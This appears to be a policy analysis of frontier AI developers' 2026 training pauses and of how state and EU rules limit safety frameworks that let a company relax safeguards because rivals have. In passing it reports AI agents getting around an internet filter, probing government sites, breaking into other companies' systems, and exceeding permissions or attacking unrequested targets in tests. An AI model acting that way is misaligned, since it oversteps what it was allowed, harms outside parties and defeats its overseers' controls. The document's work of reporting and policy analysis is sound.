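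The text supports the later date, because the halt applies to models that have reached Critical. But that reading lets the company prepare its safeguards during the period of uncertainty and find that the model has reached Critical once they are ready, so the halt may never interrupt anything. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the safeguards were adequate, because the framework in force at the release didn't set a standard for Critical safeguards.

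OpenAI was nonetheless more cautious than the rule required. It published the warning 25 days before the formal rating, when it could have waited for a firmer result, and it accepted restrictions that slowed its work. It also kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities from most users. In November it took the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical and gave to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reports that the model had helped to build working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI still planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

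OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the changes to Astra's possible Critical rating and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. It doesn't list rivals as a reason. The attack makes it hard to tell how OpenAI would have responded to the test results alone, because the company had just seen models with weaker cyber abilities than Astra's break into another company.

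### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter that limited which internet addresses it could reach, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

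In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something its own models had done. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the length of the pause depended on its own progress rather than on what rivals did.

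This pause probably set OpenAI back more than any of its others. It covered evaluation and tool use as well as training, and it came while competitors were releasing new models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI has acknowledged that the pause hurt its competitive position but hasn't quantified the harm.

Days after the pause began, OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

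This is the clearest example in these two years of early detection leading a developer to withhold a model. The tests found the problem before the public had access, and OpenAI gave up a flagship release while rivals were close, without requiring proof that the model had already caused serious harm outside the company.

But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts won't want one that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that is dangerous because it obeys its users perfectly, such as one that would help a novice make a pathogen. Customers have much less reason to demand protection against that, because the harm would mostly fall on other people, so competitor clauses matter most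 in such cases.

OpenAI also doesn't withhold every model with this kind of flaw. AISI tested a pre-release version of the original Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra with the classifiers on, so users didn't get the version that AISI tested. OpenAI seems to have judged that safeguards could contain the problem in the original Astra but not yet in its successor.

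### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his essay. Amodei writes that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that it needed the extra weeks mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment.

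He calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Epoch AI's scores, a leading model typically stayed ahead of other companies' models for about nine weeks. If the delay postponed the next release by six weeks, it would use up two thirds of such a lead.

It may postpone the release by less, because Anthropic can use the time and computing power to improve models it has already pretrained. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished one generation of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

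Other evidence suggests that the change was real. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic included the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches is otherwise scathing about the announcement, but accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start.

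Anthropic has also moved staff, which is harder to explain as a routine gap between training stages. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

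Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, said the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Those events may well have influenced the higher standard Anthropic later set for itself.

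Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the delay, because the company hadn't concluded that any of its models was "highly capable". METR had disputed the company's finding on AI research. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving 1.3 to 3 times faster, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If METR is right, the delay resembles what the policy would have required of a company with a clear lead, though Anthropic didn't justify the delay that way.

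The delay also didn't depend on other companies. Tech Trenches contrasts it with Anthropic's June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blog had called that a promise Anthropic would never have to keep. Since November, Anthropic has also been trying a rule on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, but Anthropic decides which work qualifies and hasn't said that anyone outside the company will check.

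### Why short pauses are easier to accept

Most of these decisions followed failures in the developer's own systems, and most of those with a known length lasted weeks.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Incident in the developer's own systems beforehand? | Known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | A new model's dangerous abilities | None cited | About four months |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Yes, the Hugging Face attack | 25 days from the warning to the Critical rating |
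| OpenAI pauses training in September | Agents that got around controls | Yes | No end date set in advance |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that exceeded its permissions in tests | Yes | Past its planned October release |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard for security and alignment | Yes, though Amodei says none caused the delay | At least six weeks |

The record is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept some competitive disadvantage. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a long delay, or how a company would act if it had no recent embarrassment and could earn a great deal by matching a careless rival.

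An argument from another commenter on StanislavKrym's post helps explain the difference. Suppose a company thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it first, but only 60% if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping permanently would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The same reasoning can favor a short delay. Suppose six weeks of extra safety work would raise the company's own figure from 80% to 85% but give a rival, whose figure is 60%, some chance of getting there first. If the company would otherwise have been first, the delay is worth it as long as the rival's chance rises by less than 20 percentage points. At exactly 20 points, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%, the same as without the delay. If the extra work raised the company's figure only to 82%, the limit would be about 9 points.

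A pause of a few weeks might stay within these limits, but a pause of a year probably wouldn't if rivals are only a few months behind. The calculation depends heavily on how confident the company is that it is safer than its rivals, and every developer can believe that it is. If two companies each put their own chance of success at 80% and the other's at 60%, at least one is wrong, but both will refuse to stop first.

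Financial pressure doesn't always push developers to move faster. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it does suggest that they didn't see six weeks as a serious loss. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have lost less by holding back than they would have from a pause that let a rival take a lasting lead.

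### Google DeepMind speeds up

Google DeepMind, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon came out between 13 October and 18 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The research firm SemiAnalysis had dropped the company from its list of frontier laboratories only that August, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

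Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, discussed the recovery with the Financial Times in late November. He credited much of the improvement, and the faster pace of releases, to AI systems that help develop their successors. He said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said Google would keep humans in charge of the process because of the danger of losing control.

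The interview appeared at about the same time that Amodei announced Anthropic had delayed its next model, partly to make it safer before AI could speed up AI research even further. Kavukcuoglu said the same kind of acceleration was a reason for Google's success. He didn't explain how Google uses AI this way, so outsiders can't judge how close its models are to the critical levels for AI research in Google's own framework.

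Google's fast progress does not show that it cut safeguards to take advantage of its rivals' pauses. Kavukcuoglu traced much of that progress to decisions made six or seven months earlier, well before OpenAI stopped training in September. Google had also reported adding mitigations to Gemini 4 Argon. Neither the release dates nor the interview shows whether Google maintained its safeguards.

They do show that a pause at one company needn't slow the others. Amodei expects good practices to spread partly through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also argues that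 by staying at the frontier to set an example, Anthropic encourages rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety.

Hiring may spread a new monitoring tool or a stricter security rule, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up a lead, and a company that has just regained its place at the frontier has more to lose than most companies. By the end of November, Google had not announced a comparable delay, and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reported that the four releases had helped Google compete more effectively with OpenAI and Anthropic.

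## Laws and shared rules that limit relaxation

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none of these laws sets a minimum level of safeguards. A developer can therefore lawfully write a competitor clause into its framework and use it, if it meets any conditions it attached to the clause. The European Union's Code of Practice is stricter, because a developer that adopts it may proceed only if it finds the risk from its model acceptable, although the developer writes its own criteria for making that judgment.

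### How the state laws make a framework binding

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and internal use of its models. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

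The duty of a company to comply with its own framework matters most for competitor clauses. OpenAI's clause, for example, permits weaker safeguards only if the company publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than its rival. If a company with a similar clause lowers its safeguards without acknowledging it publicly, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

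This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that blocks only 80% of dangerous biology requests breaks its framework if it promised to block 95%, but may not if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The attorney general could enforce almost nothing in a clause as vague as Google DeepMind's former warning that its adoption "may depend" on others.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than a day's revenue. A lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation, and a long-running breach might count as several violations.

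California's disclosure rules also leave gaps. A company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can relax its safeguards before explaining why. If the framework describes safeguards only in general terms, the company may be able to drop one without changing the text. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. But if it only loosens a separate classifier that screens users' requests, it could argue that the model hasn't changed.

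Employees may be the best check on a company quietly relaxing its safeguards. California protects staff who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report directly to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and normally share its reports with their directors every quarter. Outsiders would struggle to find out that a company had relied on a rival's weak safeguards without meeting its own conditions, but an employee could report it.

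### The minimum that New York removed

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set a minimum safety standard by barring large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek a court order as well as a fine.

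New York's governor signed an earlier version of the State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish a framework, comply with it and justify material changes within 30 days, but it no longer bans unreasonable risk. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

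Under the original ban, a developer could still have cited rivals in its defense. It could have claimed that a risk was reasonable because attackers already had an equally useful model. The first version of the law also held a developer responsible for harm by another person only if, among other conditions, the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. A developer might have argued that its safeguards would have prevented nothing, since the attacker would have gone to a competitor. But a court could have rejected that argument and stopped the deployment. Under the amended law, a company that follows a permissive framework has little it must justify.

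### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The penalties match New York's, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

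The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report must describe material departures from the law's requirements and the reasons for them, and must assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

For a competitor clause, an annual audit is a real improvement over relying on the company's word. If the framework requires the company to rigorously confirm a rival's failings, the auditor can ask to see the evidence. But the auditor checks compliance with the framework and the law's other requirements, and has no duty to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough and no right to inspect the rival. The audit may also come too late, because a leading model has typically stayed ahead of other companies' models for only about nine weeks.

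### Rivals' answers don't count as public information

All three state laws limit one version of the marginal-risk argument. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information already available in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so it doesn't exclude information available only from another foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model.

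A developer can therefore exclude an answer that is also in a textbook, but not one that is available only from a rival's chatbot. Under this rule, as under Google DeepMind's baseline without generative AI, a dangerous capability still counts however many companies offer it. The rule is less clear about a rival's answers that somebody has posted on a public website, because the website isn't a foundation model but the information came from one.

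The exclusion also applies only to information. A model that works out why a novice's experiment failed provides help that a textbook can't, even if every fact it uses is public.

However, the definition determines only which risks a framework must address. The company must have a process for assessing and reducing those risks, but it can still conclude that a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards. It might also argue that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack if the attacker could have used another model, though the narrow exclusion suggests that lawmakers didn't want AI substitutes to count.

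### The EU's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary means of meeting them. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. They must do the same with every update, and include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

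The most important rule is in the chapter's fourth commitment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, strengthening its safeguards and assessing it again.

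Each signatory defines acceptable risk for itself, within limits. For the main dangers, it must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier requires and leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests underestimate a model or attackers get around its protections. It must then justify all of this to the AI Office.

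The Code neither expressly allows nor expressly forbids a company to take a rival's weak safeguards into account. It asks signatories to gather outside information and suggests methods such as market analyses of other models' capabilities. A signatory could use such an analysis to argue that its own model makes harm only slightly more likely. But relaxing safeguards would still be hard to justify, because a rival's release doesn't change what the signatory's model can do. The release therefore doesn't move the model to a lower tier or reduce the safeguards that the framework lists for its current tier.

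Some of the Code's standards rise when other companies improve. Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. They define best practice as the methods that providers of the models it covers accept as best at the time. One careless company can't lower this standard, since its methods wouldn't be the best. But if all the leading companies abandoned an expensive safeguard, they might stop accepting it as best practice.

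The Code's security chapter is more lenient. Its commitment to secure models doesn't cover a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is effectively a competitor clause in a shared rule. The exemption applies automatically once an open-weight model surpasses the signatory's model, rather than merely matching it. It requires neither an announcement nor a finding that relaxing would add no risk.

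The exemption makes sense when the danger is theft, but not when it is tampering. It also refers to capabilities in general, so it could cover an older closed model that is worse than an open-weight model at most things but better at designing pathogens. The owner of such a model should keep protecting it, and the Code would be safer if it explicitly required this.

Both the EU and California may also narrow their rules as the frontier advances. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They add that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk centers on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they want the European Commission to adjust its thresholds accordingly. California requires an annual review of whether its definitions still cover the frontier. Narrowing the rules saves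 regulators from supervising hundreds of ordinary models, but a model that could help make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so after better models exist. California's lawmakers acknowledged that models behind the frontier may eventually need a separate law.

### OpenAI's legal framework leaves out the clause

OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework contains no version of the marginal-risk clause in section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designates it as the company's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the omission doesn't repeal the clause.

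OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework could conflict if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because a rival's were weak. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimize the risk, and there is no exception for what rivals do. The same document describes the Preparedness Framework as covering, among other things, practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", which suggests extra protection rather than permission to do less. OpenAI would therefore have a weak defense if it cited section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework to justify breaking the newer framework.

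But OpenAI may be able to relax its safeguards without breaking the framework, which sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI draws on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses risk, so it could conclude that weaker safeguards were enough because similar models were already available. This reasoning is much like the looser reading of section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework, and it comes with no promise to announce that rivals influenced the decision.

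The omission also makes the clause's conditions harder to enforce. If section 4.3 were part of the framework that OpenAI designated under California's law, the attorney general could penalize the company for failing to acknowledge an adjustment or to remain more protective than its rival. It is doubtful that the attorney general can do so while the conditions are in a separate, voluntary document. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply if OpenAI falsely announced that it was more protective than a rival, unless it had made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

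The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than the public summary. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversee material updates to the public version. OpenAI promises to publish these changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, so if it ever added a competitor clause, the public should learn of it within about a month.

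### A biology safeguard under each set of rules

Suppose developer A sells access to a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. In A's tests, a classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests. On 1 March 2028, A loosens the classifier so that it blocks 70%, because biologists have complained about refusals. A cites rival B, whose similar model blocks only 50%.

In California, the result depends mainly on A's framework. If the framework commits A to 95% without exception, A has broken it. If A amends the framework on 1 March, it has until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons. If the framework contains a competitor clause, A can follow the clause instead if it meets the conditions. If the framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, A may not have to publish anything until it releases its next model.

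New York's amended law gives much the same result, though A's framework must describe its methods "in detail", which could make a vague promise harder to defend. It also lets a company argue that someone else is responsible for any harm. A could blame B if an attacker had used B's model, but that wouldn't excuse A for breaking its own framework.

In Illinois, A's next auditor could examine how A measured B's 50% and whether A followed its own procedure. If the auditor delivered its report in January 2029, the public might not see the findings until February, almost a year after the change.

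Under the EU Code, A would have to explain why its risk is still acceptable with a 70% blocking rate. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish a new risk assessment and update its report before offering the changed version. A might object that the classifier is separate from the model, but the lower blocking rate would probably undermine A's original justification, and A would then have to update its report anyway.

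The EU report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which A's justification would fail. If A relies on B's weak safeguards, one obvious condition is B improving them. If B later blocked 90% of dangerous requests, A would have to reassess its own risk and strengthen its safeguards if that risk was no longer acceptable. OpenAI's clause has no explicit provision like this for restoring safeguards to their original level.

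| Rules | Minimum level of safeguards | When A must explain the change | Can B's weak safeguards count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | Within 30 days, if it materially changes its framework | Yes, if A's framework allows it |
| New York, original version | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | On publishing a materially changed protocol, though without a required justification | Arguably, in judging what is reasonable |
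| New York, as amended | None | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, from 2028 | None | As in California, with a yearly audit | As in California |
| EU Code | Acceptable risk, by A's own criteria | In a report to the AI Office, before release if the model itself changes | Arguably, but A must justify it |

### From separate promises to a common minimum

Under the state laws, developers A and B can both comply with very different safeguards. A shared rule would hold both to the same minimum, so neither could cite the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for agreed capability limits comes close to such a rule but doesn't settle how the limits would be enforced. Anthropic doesn't commit to following its own recommendations for the industry if other developers don't.

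A common minimum should be fixed rather than tied to what developers currently do. Suppose three developers' safeguards stop 80%, 70% and 40% of attackers, and anyone who can get past strong safeguards can also get past weaker ones. Attackers use the weakest model, so 60% of them succeed. Requiring every developer to stop at least 60% of attackers would reduce this to 40%. Requiring each developer to match the industry average would set the minimum at about 63% at first, but it would fall if the strongest developers relaxed their safeguards.

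Even a fixed minimum could encourage the first two developers to drop to 60, which would weaken the backstop they provide and increase the dangers that add up across companies. A good shared rule would therefore also require developers to justify weakening any safeguards that exceed the minimum. The EU Code partly does this through its reports.

Regulators also need a measure of capability that works across companies. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers can calculate perplexity during training with little computation, so regulators could get warning of a dangerous model before anyone has finished building it.

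Comparing models by perplexity can mislead, though, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 8 on tokens that average four characters, and another has a perplexity of 16 on tokens that average six. The first needs three bits per token, or 0.75 per character, while the second needs four bits per token, or 0.67 per character. The second model is the better predictor despite its higher perplexity. A fair rule would compare bits per character, using text outside every model's training data.

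Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model can make a weapon or break into a network. Later training and better tools can greatly increase those abilities without improving the model's predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity would work better as an early trigger for direct tests than as a measure of danger.

### Who could verify a shared rule

An auditor like the one Illinois requires could check each company's tests and safeguards, and OpenAI already plans to let four outside organizations assess its own. Comparing companies is harder because Illinois allows a developer to restrict note-taking, make auditors work on its premises and require confidentiality. These precautions protect trade secrets and model weights, but they could stop an auditor who works for two competitors from telling either one how their safeguards compare.

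The EU's AI Office is better placed to check whether a company has misjudged a rival's safeguards, because it receives largely unredacted reports from every signatory to the Code. It could do this without giving the company the details. That would address the main practical weakness of clauses that depend on a rival's conduct, which is that companies usually know too little about each other. The Code doesn't give the AI Office this task, and the Code's chairs warned in 2025 that the office needed many more technical staff. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

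A verifier would also need to know about models before their release. Illinois, California and New York require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Quarterly summaries can show long-term trends, but a rival could catch up in seven weeks, between one summary and the next. A shared rule would need to require developers to give notice when a model passes the agreed limit.

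### Competition law

Competition law in the United States and the EU restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they produce or when they sell it. If the leading developers privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a competition authority could investigate even if the companies had acted for safety. Companies that prefer mutual restraint, as in the assurance game, might therefore avoid the discussions needed to arrange it.

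The legal risk of an agreement between competing AI developers depends on what it covers. Sharing a test of how safeguards handle dangerous biology requests is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because each company can still compete once its safeguards pass. A government requirement is safer still, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with each other. They would also have less reason to exchange commercial plans if each reported to an independent body.

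The existing laws don't remove this problem. California asks developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which gives common standards an official role. But the duties under its law add to those under other laws rather than replacing them, and New York's act has a similar provision. Samwald and colleagues encourage agreements to share safety information, but only if they comply with EU law. So a company that coordinated with its rivals couldn't rely on these texts as an exemption.

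### Developers who stay outside

An agreement can still be useful if one developer refuses. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.6%. If all five cut their risk to 1%, the total falls to 4.9%. If only four do, it falls to 5.9%, achieving almost four fifths of the possible reduction. A rule that lapsed whenever one developer refused would lose that reduction.

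One company's refusal can matter far more for misuse, especially if the company publishes its model weights. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so it can apply to a foreign company that sells access there. But once a foreign developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can download them and run the model anywhere. A fine would come too late to prevent that, and might be impossible to collect from a company with no business in New York.

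Another gap is that none of the three state laws requires a developer with less than $500 million in revenue to write or follow a framework, even if it trains a very powerful model and releases the weights. The developer still has some duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious incidents.

Stronger rules for closed models can't fix this, but a shared rule can limit which safeguards developers relax in response. Once an open-weight model matches closed models on a capability, closed developers could relax refusals for that capability while keeping the controls that stop their own models from escaping or attacking other systems. They should also keep refusals for anything the open-weight model does less well.

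### Whether shared rules protect incumbents

Critics can object that shared rules help the companies already in the lead. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but takes 10% of the budget of a company that spends $20 million a year. Leading developers can also influence what counts as best practice. If they set a capability limit just above their current models, they could keep selling those models, while any challenger that tried to overtake them would face expensive new tests.

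Because of the revenue limit, only large companies have to pay for frameworks and audits, which addresses much of the objection about cost. New York also divides the cost of administering its law among large developers. The EU Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

But these exemptions can also leave out a company that should be covered. New York's original law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. A start-up that had spent $200 million but sold little would have had to meet the law's safety requirements. Under the amended law, it doesn't need a framework until its revenue passes $500 million. This exemption is good for competition, but the start-up could release a model with careless safeguards, which larger companies could then cite when they relax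 their own.

A threshold based on capability would be fairer than one based only on revenue, because companies whose models had the same dangerous ability would have the same duties. Public funding for tests and audits could keep their cost from excluding small developers. The limits should also apply to models already on sale, so that an established company couldn't exempt its own products by writing the rule after releasing them.
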